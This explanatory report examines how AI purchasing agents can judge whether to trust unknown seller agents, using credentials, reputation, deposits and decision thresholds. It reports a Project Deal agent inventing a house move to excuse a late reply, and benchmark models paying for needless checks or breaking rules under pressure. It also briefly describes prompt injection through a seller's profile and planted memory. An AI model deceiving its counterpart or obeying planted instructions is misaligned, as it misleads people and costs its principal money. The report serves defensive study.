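# How AI Agents Can Decide Whether to Trust an Unknown Agent: Relevant Evidence and Ways to Verify It

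## What problem does an agent face when it meets an unknown agent?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions such as negotiating and paying on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. An agent will often meet another agent it has never dealt with, and must decide whether to deal with it and on what terms, even though the other agent can claim anything about itself. Merchants faced this problem in foreign ports long before AI existed, and computer scientists have been building formal models of trust between programs since the 1990s.

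Suppose a company wants a dataset with the duplicates and errors already removed, and its purchasing agent finds a seller agent that offers one for $1,000, payable in advance. The data would be worth $1,250 to the company, so the company gains $250 if the seller delivers and loses $1,000 if the seller takes the money and sends worthless data. Even odds of honest delivery are therefore far too low to justify the purchase. In this example, the buyer's agent is the deciding agent and the seller's agent is the stranger.

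The buyer's agent sees a profile (a short structured file listing a name, skills and a price), a web address, a payment address such as a cryptocurrency wallet, and fluent, prompt, polite messages about the data. The seller's side supplies all of this, and a fraudster could put it together in minutes.

The buyer's agent does not know whether the dataset exists, whether anybody has cleaned it, whether the seller has any right to sell it, or how earlier customers fared. It also does not know who operates the seller's agent. The operator runs the software, and may be neither the agent's principal nor the developer of its model. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should go beyond a name or wallet address and tie together the operator, the service address, the model or software version, the authority over the wallet, the permitted tasks and the evidence of past behaviour.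 The buyer's agent has only the service address and somewhere to send money.

### Trust, trustworthiness and authentication

Trust is the deciding agent's willingness to risk a loss, and it is specific to a task. The buyer's agent might trust the seller with $5 for a sample but not with $1,000. Trustworthiness is a property of the stranger, and consists of its competence, its honesty and its freedom from tampering. A stranger can have some of these qualities without the others. An honest seller may have a cleaning program that deletes good records, and a competent seller may be a thief. Even when the seller is honest and competent, someone else may have taken control of its agent and made it give out a different payment address.

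In *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, Hu and Rong (2025) borrow the philosopher Onora O'Neill's idea that the task is to trust the trustworthy but not the untrustworthy. An agent can fail by paying a fraudster, which loses the company $1,000, or by turning away an honest seller, which loses the $250 the company would have gained. An agent that refuses every stranger avoids the first loss but incurs the second whenever the seller is honest.

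Authentication is the much narrower matter of knowing which cryptographic key a message came from. For example, the certificate behind a secure web page lets a browser confirm that it has reached the site at that address, but anyone who registered the address this morning can have one. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) points out that such certificates authenticate domains, not conduct. Authentication still matters because without it the buyer's agent cannot attach a promise, a rating or a debt to anyone in particular.

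### Keys, signatures, hashes and credentials

Nearly every way of checking a stranger's statements rests on a few cryptographic tools.

A **key pair** is two mathematically linked numbers that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. To make a **digital signature**, the owner's software combines the private key with a message. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature matches the message. If even one digit of the message has changed, such as a digit in a price, the check fails. Forging a signature that passes without the private key would take more computing power than anyone has.

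If the seller's agent signs the offer "cleaned dataset, $1,000, delivery within an hour" with its private key, the buyer can later show a third party that the holder of that key made the offer. The signature doesn't prove that the holder intends to honor the offer. It also doesn't prove that the holder is the seller's agent, because anyone who steals the key can produce valid signatures.

A **hash** is a short fingerprint of a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same result. The seller can commit to a file by giving its hash before payment. After delivery, the buyer's agent recomputes the hash. A match means that the seller did not swap the file in between, but the file could still contain nothing but random numbers.

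A **credential** is a statement about an agent that a named issuer has signed. Suppose a business register signs the statement that the holder of a certain public key acts for a certain data company until March 2027. The buyer's agent would check it in steps:

1. It checks the register's signature with the register's public key.
2. It checks the expiry date and whether the register has since revoked the credential.
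3. It sends the seller a fresh random number to sign. Only the holder of the matching private key can do this, so a copied credential is no use to an impostor.

The first step assumes that the buyer's agent already has the register's true public key and trusts its records. A root of trust is a key, issuer or device that the agent accepts without further proof, and every chain of checks ends in one.

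Hu and Rong list several weaknesses of credentials: a careless or captured issuer, slow revocation, and a loose tie between the credential and the agent's key. Birch (2026) adds in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that if the chain of authority starts with a shell company, the agent's credential is "a well-signed statement about nobody". The buyer then has no one to sue, even if the cryptography is flawless.

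### What language models change

An unfamiliar human seller usually has a name, a body and a career they could lose. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe that agent identities are transient, that an operator can start many instances from one specification, and that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to an agent. Those deterrents can apply only to a person or company behind the agent, if the buyer can find one.

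New identities are easy to create in practice. Xiong and colleagues studied ERC-8004, an open registry in which anyone can list an agent on Ethereum and related blockchains. On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions created 15,607 of the 32,343 registered agents, nearly half. A name can also pass to a new owner, because each registry entry is a transferable token. Even without a transfer, an operator can replace the model or rewrite its instructions in minutes while keeping the same key and web address. What a buyer learned about a seller last month may therefore not apply to the system now using that name.

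Fluent text has lost most of its value as evidence. A detailed explanation of how someone removed duplicate records used to suggest that the writer had done the work, or was at least a fraudster willing to spend hours faking it. A language model can now write one in seconds. It may also write a false one without any intent to deceive, since models sometimes make up facts, including facts about their own abilities.

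Reading the evidence can also be dangerous. Language models take instructions as text, so an attacker can steer them by planting instructions in what they read. This attack is called prompt injection. For example, the seller's profile might contain an instruction to skip the sample and pay at once. How often current agents follow such instructions has to be measured, but the buyer's agent is exposed to them because it can't assess a profile without reading it. The seller's agent has the same weakness, so even an honest seller's agent may be following instructions that an earlier customer slipped in.

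### Six bases of trust

Hu and Rong compared the protocols that companies and developers proposed for dealings between agents and sorted the grounds for trust into six types. Their labels are in brackets where they differ from the ones used here.

| Basis of trust | In the $1,000 data purchase | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description (Claim) | The seller's profile lists "cleaned data, 99% accurate" | Anyone can write it |
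| Endorsed credential (Brief) | A business register has signed a statement tying the seller's key to a company | It covers only what the issuer checked, on the day of the check |
| Proof | The seller supplies cryptographic or hardware-signed evidence that a particular cleaning program ran on the file | The program may be the wrong one for the job |
| Stake | The seller puts down a deposit that it loses if the data prove bad | Somebody has to establish the fault |
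| Reputation | Forty earlier buyers have rated the seller | The raters may be the seller under other names |
| Constraint | The buyer's agent pays from a wallet with a spending cap and opens the file in an isolated environment | It limits the damage and gives no information about the seller |

A credential or a rating is evidence about what the seller is like. A deposit can also change the seller's incentives, and a spending cap limits spending whatever the seller is like. Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough and that checks should become stricter as the stakes rise. They propose four tiers. Self-descriptions and credentials are enough for reading public information, while small reversible payments call for signed instructions and small refundable bonds. Consequential actions need hardware attestations or mathematical proofs, with deposits sized to the worst loss,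 and life-critical actions also need human oversight.

This comparison is conceptual, not experimental, and it is hard to apply to the data purchase. An advance of $1,000 is neither small nor easily reversible, so it seems to belong with the consequential actions. But the whole gain from the deal is $250, which has to cover every proof, deposit and audit, so even a technically excellent check can cost more than the deal would gain.

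### How far agents already trade with strangers

How much of this an agent must do itself depends on the setting. Reid and colleagues distinguish settings by what governs the agents. Where one organisation runs every agent, trust comes from provenance. Where several organisations accept common rules, trust is mediated by those rules. In open settings with no shared authority, trust is "verified or absent".

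Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is an example of trust based on provenance. The company recruited 69 employees, gave each a budget of $100, and had its model Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack with no human stepping in. In the version that counted, they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

None of these agents had to check whether the seller existed. The buyers and sellers were colleagues, so an employee who failed to bring in the snowboard would have had to explain this to the buyer at work. All the agents ran on one company's models, and Anthropic had promised that the exchanges would really take place. Employees then made the exchanges in person.

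Even so, two of the findings are relevant to dealing with unknown agents. First, one agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, blamed a late reply on moving into a new place. It invented the move even though the market was friendly and it had nothing to gain. Second, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model in parallel runs. Agents using the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and, as buyers, paid $2.45 less. Participants rated the deals equally fair whichever model represented them, so a principal may not notice that its agent has done badly. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which employees in six offices traded books, was also a market among colleagues. Anthropic says it did not make the first market especially adversarial, and warns that prompt injection could become a problem in commerce between agents.

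Consumer shopping agents mostly work under mediated trust. When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain in November 2026, fourteen retail and travel companies took part, including Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's, according to Business Quarter's *Meta brings agentic commerce to Britain* (2026). An agent buying from Sainsbury's does not need to check whether Sainsbury's is real, and it is usually the shop that has to decide whether to trust the agent. Birch reports that Mastercard lets only registered agents transact on its network. Amazon blocked Muse from its store in September, and *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reports that the two companies were in talks two months later.

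The amounts agents spend are growing fast from almost nothing. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), based on the company's own merchant network, puts agents' orders over the Black Friday period at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season, with an average order of $218. Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in agent-placed orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. Over the same days a year earlier, Stripe processed $40 billion in total, 2,000 times as much. Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) reports that only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them. It also describes a Visa test of 22 agents in which only 57% of shopping trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many failed because the agent misread what the shopper wanted, which checking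 the seller would not fix.

The open setting, where the data purchase belongs, is less active than its totals suggest. Xiong and colleagues found that the ERC-8004 registry listed more than 170,000 agents by May 2026, but only roughly 12,000 of them (3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain) had a valid registration file with at least one service address. Payments are also numerous, but most are very small. The x402 protocol lets a program pay for a web service in digital dollars as part of the request itself. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis showing that x402 had carried more than 138 million payments on the blockchain Base by the third quarter of 2026, over 87% of them for less than ten cents.

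*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced who paid whom on the same blockchain over 280 days to June 2026. Of 136.7 million payments, 21% went from a wallet to itself or round a closed loop, and another 64% stayed inside a cluster of linked wallets. Payments within a cluster are not necessarily fraud, since a platform that holds its customers' wallets would leave the same trace. Of the $44.1 million paid, only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service that the researchers could name. Independent trade may be much higher, up to about $20 million, because many recipients are unidentified.

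They also matched the protocol's main catalogue of services against the payment record. Its 25,163 listings on Base used 811 distinct payment addresses, of which 624 had ever received a payment. The median address among those 624 had received $3.96 in total. A buyer's agent that offered such a seller $1,000 would be offering about 250 times the seller's past earnings.

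## Which facts about a stranger should change the decision?

A seller whose payment address has received $3.96 in total may be a fraud or an honest newcomer. The buyer's agent will rarely know which, so it has to work out the minimum probability of honesty that would make the purchase worth the risk. A fact about the seller matters if it could move the agent's estimate from one side of that threshold to the other.

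### The decision threshold

Let *g* be the gain from an honest deal, *l* the loss from a dishonest one, and *p* the probability that the seller is honest. Buying gains *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l* on average, and walking away gains nothing. Buying is therefore better when

*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

With a gain of $250 and a loss of $1,000, the threshold is 1,000/1,250, or 0.80, so honesty has to be more than four times as likely as dishonesty.

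The formula is based only on the average result over many such purchases. A company that could not survive losing $1,000 should set its threshold above 0.80. The formula also leaves out any cost of refusing. If going without the data for another week would cost the company $125, the threshold falls to (1,000 − 125)/1,250, or 0.70.

### How evidence changes the probability

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the stranger is trustworthy than if the stranger is not. The agent updates by multiplying its prior odds that the stranger is trustworthy by this ratio.

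Suppose the buyer's agent starts with even odds that the seller is honest, and that 90% of honest sellers and 15% of cheats hold a certain credential. (All rates in this example are illustrative.) The ratio is 90/15, or 6. If the seller has the credential, the odds rise from 1:1 to 6:1, a probability of 6/7, or 0.86. That is above the threshold, so buying gains about $71 on average.

Suppose the seller has also written "verified supplier" in its own profile, and that honest sellers and cheats use this phrase equally often. The ratio is 1, so the probability does not change.

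Failing to produce the credential is also evidence. Only 10% of honest sellers lack it, compared with 85% of cheats, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.12. If the seller was initially as likely to be honest as not, the probability of honesty drops from 0.5 to 0.11.

The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. If only one in five sellers on a registry is honest, the same credential raises the probability from 0.20 only to 0.60, and the agent should still refuse. A credential's ratio can also fall over time, because cheats have more reason to get the credential once buyers start paying sellers who hold it. If the share of cheats holding it rises from 15% to 22.5%, the ratio falls to 4, which is just enough to bring an agent that starts from even odds to the threshold.

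Multiplying ratios works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose 60% of honest sellers and 20% of cheats can produce a good reference, so a good reference has a ratio of 3. Two independent references would have a combined ratio of 9 and raise the probability that the seller is honest from 0.50 to 0.90. But if one customer wrote both under different names, any seller with the first reference also has the second, so the second has a ratio of 1. The probability is then only 0.75, and an agent that counted both references as independent would make a purchase it should have refused.

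Wang, Hang and Singh (2014), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, add up the good and bad outcomes in different reports only when the reports reached the buyer by paths that do not overlap. Overlap between AI agents can be hard to spot. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, argues that agents built from similar data and prompts often make identical mistakes, so approval from five reviewing agents that run on one model may be worth little more than approval from one.

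Wang and colleagues also distinguish the probability of a good outcome from how certain that probability is. A seller with one good outcome in two and a seller with 100 in 200 both have a 50% record. Under a standard estimate that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, one more good outcome raises the first seller's estimated success rate to 60%, but the second's to just over 50%. New facts therefore matter most when little is known about a stranger.

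### Seven kinds of fact

An honest seller can still deliver unusable data. If the seller is honest with probability 0.86 and an honest seller's cleaning works 90% of the time, the probability of usable data is 0.77, which is below the threshold. The buyer's agent also needs to know how competent the seller is and who controls the seller's agent right now.

| Fact | What it predicts | What it leaves open | How fast it goes stale |
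|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the agent | Whether the buyer has anyone to complain to or sue | Whether the data are any good | Slowly, unless the company is sold or dissolved |
| What it is authorised to do | Whether the sale binds the seller's principal | Whether the agent will use its authority honestly | At expiry or revocation |
| Competence at this task | The quality of the file | Whether the seller will deliver it | With each change of software or type of data |
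| Model and instructions | General tendencies and known weaknesses | The effects of memory, tools and operator | At each update, often without notice |
| Incentives and expected future dealings | Whether cheating would pay | Competence | As soon as the seller plans to leave the market |
| Past conduct | Behaviour in similar deals | Behaviour in larger or different ones | Gradually, or at once after a major change |
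| Whether someone has hijacked it | Whether the other facts apply at the moment | Whether its operator is honest | Within a single message |

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call the link between an agent's actions and a responsible human "thin" identity, and compare it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. "Thick" identity means picking out the AI agent itself as a distinct, lasting unit with coherent goals. A buyer that wants its $1,000 back mainly needs thin identity. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law will need both, because agents make many decisions that no human reviews, and holding humans liable will not always deter the agents.

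Authority is separate from identity. The seller's agent may belong to a real data company that licensed the dataset from someone else and has no right to resell it. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, a survey by Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), also treats authorisation as its own category, including whether permissions stay valid as one agent delegates to another. The survey groups identity and capability in one category. It is better for a buyer to assess identity and capability separately, since a company's identity may stay the same for years while its agent's competence changes overnight.

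Competence also varies with the input. A program that cleans English addresses well may ruin Japanese ones. Mittal proposes that agents publish their accuracy on a named test, the conditions that lower it, the software version and an expiry date. The seller may also pass parts of the job to other agents. If three agents in a chain each get their part right 85% of the time and errors are independent, the final result is right only 61% of the time.

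A test of competence reveals little about honesty. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* distinguishes capabilities (what an agent can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). For example, an agent may be able to deceive but rarely do so. The paper lists properties that may predict how agents treat each other, including whether an agent keeps commitments even to its own disadvantage, how much it values future rewards and how easily others can exploit it. The list came from an expert workshop, and how well each property predicts behaviour is still largely unmeasured.

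A buyer can roughly estimate a seller's incentives from the seller's costs. Suppose cleaning the data costs the seller $600. An honest sale earns it $400, while sending a worthless file earns it $1,000, or $600 more. If getting caught would lose the seller two future sales at $400 each, a seller that is caught ends up worse off than if it had been honest. But this reasoning is more reliable for the operator than for its agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that current language-model agents are not very strategic and that small changes in framing can alter what they do.

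Agents already act on past conduct. In the puzzle games of *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), agents could pay to check what a partner told them. They checked less once a partner had been reliable for several games, and agents without a summary of earlier games checked far more. But *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Records can also become outdated. Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which an agent that quickly forgets a seller's old behaviour can follow changes but has less evidence, while one that remembers everything reacts slowly when an honest seller turns bad.

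If an agent has been hijacked, the other facts about it may not matter. The company may be real, the credential valid and the record excellent, yet the payment address may be an attacker's. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of security in commerce between agents, therefore treats an agent's integrity, its authority to pay and trust between agents as separate problems, and shows how an attack on one can cause a loss in another. The attack may also have happened long before the sale. Zhu and colleagues describe an agent's memory as a delayed attack surface, because planted text can sit unused until a particular request triggers it.

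### When is a changed agent still the same agent?

Suppose the seller's agent made forty good sales in the spring and its operator replaced the language model in June. The forty sales may still be evidence, depending on what stayed the same after the change.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) defines a lasting agent by its identity record, memory and software body (its code, prompts and tools). It treats the model, the program that runs it and the host machine as replaceable. By this definition, the seller's agent in July is still the same agent as in the spring, provided an authorised and traceable line of versions connects the two. Zhao and Zhao moved a working agent from one company's model to another's, and its identity, memory and task records survived. They say this does not establish that the agent behaves the same way.

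This definition suits promises and debts. If the agent promised a refund in May, the operator should still owe it after changing the model in June. A stable name is also not enough to identify an agent under this definition, because anyone who copies the agent's files to a second server has two agents with the same identifier.

To predict what the seller will do, the buyer needs evidence about its behaviour. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an agent's behaviour persists when its model changes. They gave three open-weight models, Gemma, DeepSeek and GLM, the same persona, rules and memories of having resisted pressure. They asked each model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then put it in a workplace scenario and pushed back on its decision. In 5,760 runs across 12 regulated fields,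 switching between Gemma and either of the others produced a detectable shift in behaviour, but switching between DeepSeek and GLM did not.

With the shared persona and memories, Gemma complied in 97.1% of runs and GLM in 93.8%, so GLM broke the rules about twice as often. The evidence for a shift between Gemma and DeepSeek is weaker, because the difference only just passed the statistical test and the researchers did not correct for making several comparisons. All three models expressed strong or absolute commitment to the rules in every run, so a buyer would have learned nothing by asking the seller's new model whether it would stick to the old rules.

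Memory can carry behaviour over to a new model. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had one model begin a series of linked tasks, such as shopping for compatible products, and a second model finish it using the first model's history. A small model that took over from a larger one copied the larger model's habit of writing detailed searches and completed about 35 percentage points more of the remaining shopping tasks than it did with its own history. Stronger models generally did worse after inheriting a weaker model's history. An upgrade may improve the seller's agent less than a buyer would expect from the new model's test scores.

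Undoing a change to an agent may not undo its effects. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a small experiment on an older model, GPT-4.1-mini. The agent built up memories under a self-description that favoured quick, decisive answers. The experimenter then restored the original, more cautious description but kept the memories, and reports that some of the drift in the agent's behaviour remained.

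Taken together, these results suggest roughly the following for a buyer.

| Change | What mostly survives | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The responsible company, authority, promises | Competence, behaviour under pressure, resistance to attack |
| New instructions | The responsible company, the model's basic abilities | What the agent will agree to, and how it treats customers |
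| New tools | The responsible company, the model and instructions | Competence, and which accounts and files it can reach |
| Memory erased or replaced | The responsible company, authority, the model | Competence, earlier promises, planted instructions |
| New owner | Tests of the software, if nothing else changed | Who answers for it, authority, incentives, honesty |
| Second copy | Tests of the software up to the copying | Authority, and everything the copy has done since |

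Mittal proposes a stricter rule under which any change of version voids the earlier evidence. This is safe and simple, but it discards information when a change affects only part of the work. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026), a benchmark of decisions about imperfect partners, includes a scenario in which a software update alters a partner's performance on one of three kinds of job. Earlier results on the other two still count. Similarly, the forty spring sales should count for less after June, but they may still count for something.

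A change of owner is harder to handle because the software may stay the same. A fraudster could buy the registry entry of a seller with a good record and run the same program until a large order arrives.

### Why the same seller can be good enough for one buyer and not another

Tomašev and colleagues define reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history and trust as a private threshold that depends on context. Two buyers can therefore agree about a seller's record and rightly make different decisions.

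Take three buyers who all think the seller is honest with probability 0.86:

- The first would use the data for a project where they are worth $3,000. It stands to gain $2,000 and lose $1,000, so its threshold is 0.33. It could have bought at even odds, without seeing the credential.
- The second is the company in the running example, with a threshold of 0.80. It buys because of the credential.
- The third would load the file straight into its customer database, where bad data would cause another $4,000 of damage. It stands to gain $250 and lose $5,000. Its threshold is 0.95 and it refuses.

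The threshold depends on the ratio of loss to gain, not on the size of the deal. A $10 purchase that would gain the buyer $2.50 has the same threshold of 0.80. But a larger payment gives the seller more reason to cheat, which makes honesty less likely. Forty honest sales at $5 are therefore weak evidence that the seller will be honest in a $1,000 sale.

Which facts matter also depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues list several relevant features, including how serious a failure would be, whether the buyer can reverse it, how easily the buyer can verify the result and how much sensitive information the task requires. A buyer can check a delivered file for duplicates. But if the company uploads its own customer records for the seller to clean, the seller could return a perfect file and keep a copy, and the company might never find out. Who is responsible for the agent, and whether anyone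 has hijacked it, would then matter at least as much as its accuracy.

A buyer can also lower the threshold by changing the terms of the deal, for example by paying only after delivery.

### When is a further check worth its cost?

A further check is worth something only if its result could change what the agent does. Suppose a check passes 90% of honest sellers and 15% of cheats. Without it, an agent at even odds refuses and gains nothing. With it, the agent buys only if the seller passes:

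0.5 × 0.90 × $250 − 0.5 × 0.15 × $1,000 = $37.50.

The agent should therefore pay up to $37.50 for the check. If the seller passes, another independent check of the same quality is worth $100, because the agent is now ready to buy and a failed check would stop it from risking $1,000.

The same check is worth nothing when its result can't change the decision, even if it makes the agent more or less confident. If the agent's starting probability is below 0.40, it stays below the threshold even if the seller passes, so the agent refuses either way. If the starting probability is above about 0.97, it stays above the threshold even if the seller fails, so the agent buys either way.

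No check or combination of checks can be worth more than $200 in this deal. A perfect check, which always distinguishes honest sellers from cheats, is worth most when the agent is at the threshold, where it is indifferent between buying and refusing. There it would gain the agent 0.80 × $250, or $200.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, prove a related result for agents deciding whether to recheck something they remember. In their example, an agent might reasonably use a shipping address it stored sixty days ago to send printed documents without checking it, but confirm the address before sending something valuable. As the potential harm from a mistake grows, the best choice can move from acting without a check, to checking first, to declining without a check. Declining becomes best when even a favourable result from an imperfect check would leave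 too much risk.

The data purchase follows the same pattern. Suppose an agent puts the probability that the seller is trustworthy at 0.86, could gain $250, and can run one more check as reliable as the one above. If the agent could lose less than about $176, it should buy without checking. If it could lose more than $9,000, it should refuse without checking, since even a pass would not be enough. Between those amounts, the result could change the decision, so the check is worth running if it is cheap enough.

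Often the choice is between a basic check and a more thorough one. Under the rule in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), the more thorough check is worth paying for only if its extra cost is no more than the loss it is expected to prevent. Suppose there is a one in seven chance that the data are bad, and the better check would catch 80% of bad files instead of 60%. With $1,000 at stake, the improvement is worth at most $1,000 × 1/7 × 0.20, or about $29. That figure ignores good files that the check wrongly rejects. According to the same paper, a check on incoming data cannot prevent errors the buyer makes itself. If the buyer's own software would corrupt the file anyway, even a perfect check on the seller has limited value.

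Current models often check strangers more than they should. Chu and Huang built 74 scenarios in which an agent could pay to test a partner before relying on it. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of them. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of those 32 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26, while GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly optimal decisions across the whole benchmark. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced their expected loss by 0.046. Of the 108 unnecessary tests the models bought, 61 would have been useless even if free. Some models also checked too little. Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped 8 of the 42 tests that were worth buying. The scenarios state all the probabilities and costs, but a buyer facing a real stranger has to estimate them.

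Deciding which checks to run also takes time and computing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a floor below which an agent should skip elaborate procedures, because they would cost more than the task is worth. For a ten-cent purchase over the x402 protocol, with the same ratio of gain to loss as the dataset, a perfect check is worth at most two cents. A check that costs more may still be worth running if its result stays valid for hundreds of purchases from the same seller.

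## When is a stranger's own word worth anything?

The easiest evidence to get about a stranger is its own description of itself. The phrase "verified supplier" in the seller's profile had a likelihood ratio of 1, on the assumption that honest sellers and cheats use it equally often. Economists have worked out when that assumption should hold and what can make a self-interested party's statement informative.

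### How bad sellers drive out good ones

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) analyzes the used car market, where a "lemon" is a bad car. Owners know whether their cars are good but buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for many owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average car on sale then gets worse, so buyers offer less and more owners decide not to sell.

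In Akerlof's example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times that to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But at a price of *p*, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* to them will sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, which is worth only three-quarters of *p* to a buyer. Buyers therefore refuse every price, and no cars are sold.

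The same thing can happen with datasets. Suppose 100 sellers offer cleaned data that would be worth $1,250 to a buyer, but only 45 of them are honest. The other 55 send worthless files. Cleaning costs $600 for 20 of the honest sellers and $400 for the other 25. A buyer that can't tell the sellers apart will pay at most 45% of $1,250, or about $563, so the 20 honest sellers with the higher cost leave. Only 25 of the remaining 80 sellers are honest, so a buyer will then pay at most about $391, and those 25 leave too.

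Akerlof points out that the cost of dishonesty therefore includes both the victims' losses and the lost gains from honest trades that never happen. Here, every honest seller could have created a gain of at least $650.

Honest sellers may also stay in the market but stop paying for quality. Mittal proves that if claims are free and nobody checks them, no seller gains by investing in reliability, because buyers would pay the same price anyway. In a simulation, half the sellers began with a reliability of 92% and the rest with 55%, and within a few rounds almost all were at 55%. The simulation used no language models and Mittal chose the numbers, so it illustrates the argument without measuring any real market.

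The lemons argument applies only when sellers know more than buyers. Akerlof shows that trade continues if both sides have the same estimate of each car's quality, even an uncertain one. A language-model agent may have little more information about its own accuracy than its customers do, and rewarding honesty won't correct false claims it makes by mistake.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the receiver can't verify it. Sobel and Crawford (1982) found in *Strategic Information Transmission* that when the sender knows more than the receiver and wants something slightly different, the sender will in effect report only a range that contains the truth. Communication can be more precise when their interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in one of the proofs and repaired it, so the result stands.

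For example, suppose a seller's agent inspects a customer's file and learns how many hours it will take to clean. The customer knows only that the number is between 0 and 10, with every length equally likely. The customer wants to buy exactly the hours needed, while the seller wants to sell one hour more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the hours bought and the hours it wants. The customer can't trust an exact figure from the seller, because if it did, the seller would add an hour.

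A rough description can still be credible. Suppose the seller calls anything under 3 hours a small job and anything longer a large one. The customer buys the average for each category, 1.5 hours for a small job and 6.5 for a large one. If the file needs 2 hours, the seller would like to sell 3. It truthfully says "small" because 1.5 is closer to 3 than 6.5 is. At most two categories can be credible here. If the seller wanted to sell only half an hour more than the job needs, three would be possible. If it wanted to sell at least 2.5 hours more, its messages would be uninformative.

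In the $1,000 data purchase, an honest seller and a cheat both want the buyer to pay. If one phrase earned more trust than another, both would use it, since both can say it easily, and the buyer could no longer use it to tell them apart. The same applies to promises, apologies and long descriptions of cleaning methods.

A profile can still help a buyer choose among sellers that it already has other reasons to trust. An honest seller with Spanish addresses gains little from a customer who needs Japanese ones and will complain, so its description of what its data cover is probably accurate. A cheat, however, may claim to cover every country. A seller's admission that it has no Japanese data is more credible, because an honest or dishonest seller would lose the sale by making it.

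Mittal examined three common ways for agents and tools to advertise what they can do, including the profiles used by the Agent2Agent protocol. All three describe how to request a service, but none has a field for how often the service succeeds, what evidence supports the claim, or when the claim expires.

### Signals that cost a cheat more

A stranger's statement can be informative if making it takes a lot of money or effort, but only if it takes more for the senders the recipient wants to screen out. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) makes this its central assumption: a signal can separate good job applicants from bad ones only if the good ones need less money or effort to acquire it. Spence distinguishes signals, which applicants can change, from indices such as age, which they can't.

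In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs the first group *y* and the second *y*/2, and doesn't change their productivity. Suppose the employer pays 2 to workers with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive group will skip education if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, and the more productive group will get it if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups.

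A registry could do the same with a non-refundable entry fee. Suppose an honest seller expects to make 30 deals and earn $200 on each after costs, or $6,000 in total. A cheat makes $1,000 from each fraud and expects to commit two before the registry excludes it, or $2,000 in total. A fee between $2,000 and $6,000 would leave the honest seller with a profit and the cheat with a loss, so a buyer that can see the payment can tell which kind of seller it has met. Returning under a new name wouldn't help the cheat, because it would have to pay the fee again.

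The calculation changes if the cheat can defraud ten buyers at once before anyone reports it.

| | Honest seller | Cheat excluded after two frauds | Cheat that defrauds ten buyers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected profit before the fee | $6,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Result with a $3,000 fee | Gains $3,000 | Would lose $1,000, so stays out | Gains $7,000 |
| Result with an $8,000 fee | Would lose $2,000, so stays out | Would lose $6,000, so stays out | Gains $2,000 |

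If a cheat can defraud ten buyers, no fee will keep it out and still admit the honest seller. A fee between $6,000 and $10,000 would attract only cheats, so paying it would be evidence of dishonesty. This matters for AI agents because one seller can negotiate with many buyers at the same time. Charging a fee per deal wouldn't help, because a cheat makes more per deal than an honest seller. Limiting each new seller to five open orders would help. A cheat could then take at most $5,000 in one round, so a fee between $5,000 and $6,000 would keep out cheats and still admit honest sellers.

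Even a fee that works is costly. A fee of $2,100 separates the sellers as well as one of $5,900, so the extra $3,800 adds no information. The higher fee also keeps out honest newcomers who expect only a few deals. In Spence's example, if 20% of workers are less productive and nobody signals, everyone earns the average of 1.8. With signalling, the more productive workers earn 2 but keep at most 1.5 after paying for their education, and both groups are worse off.

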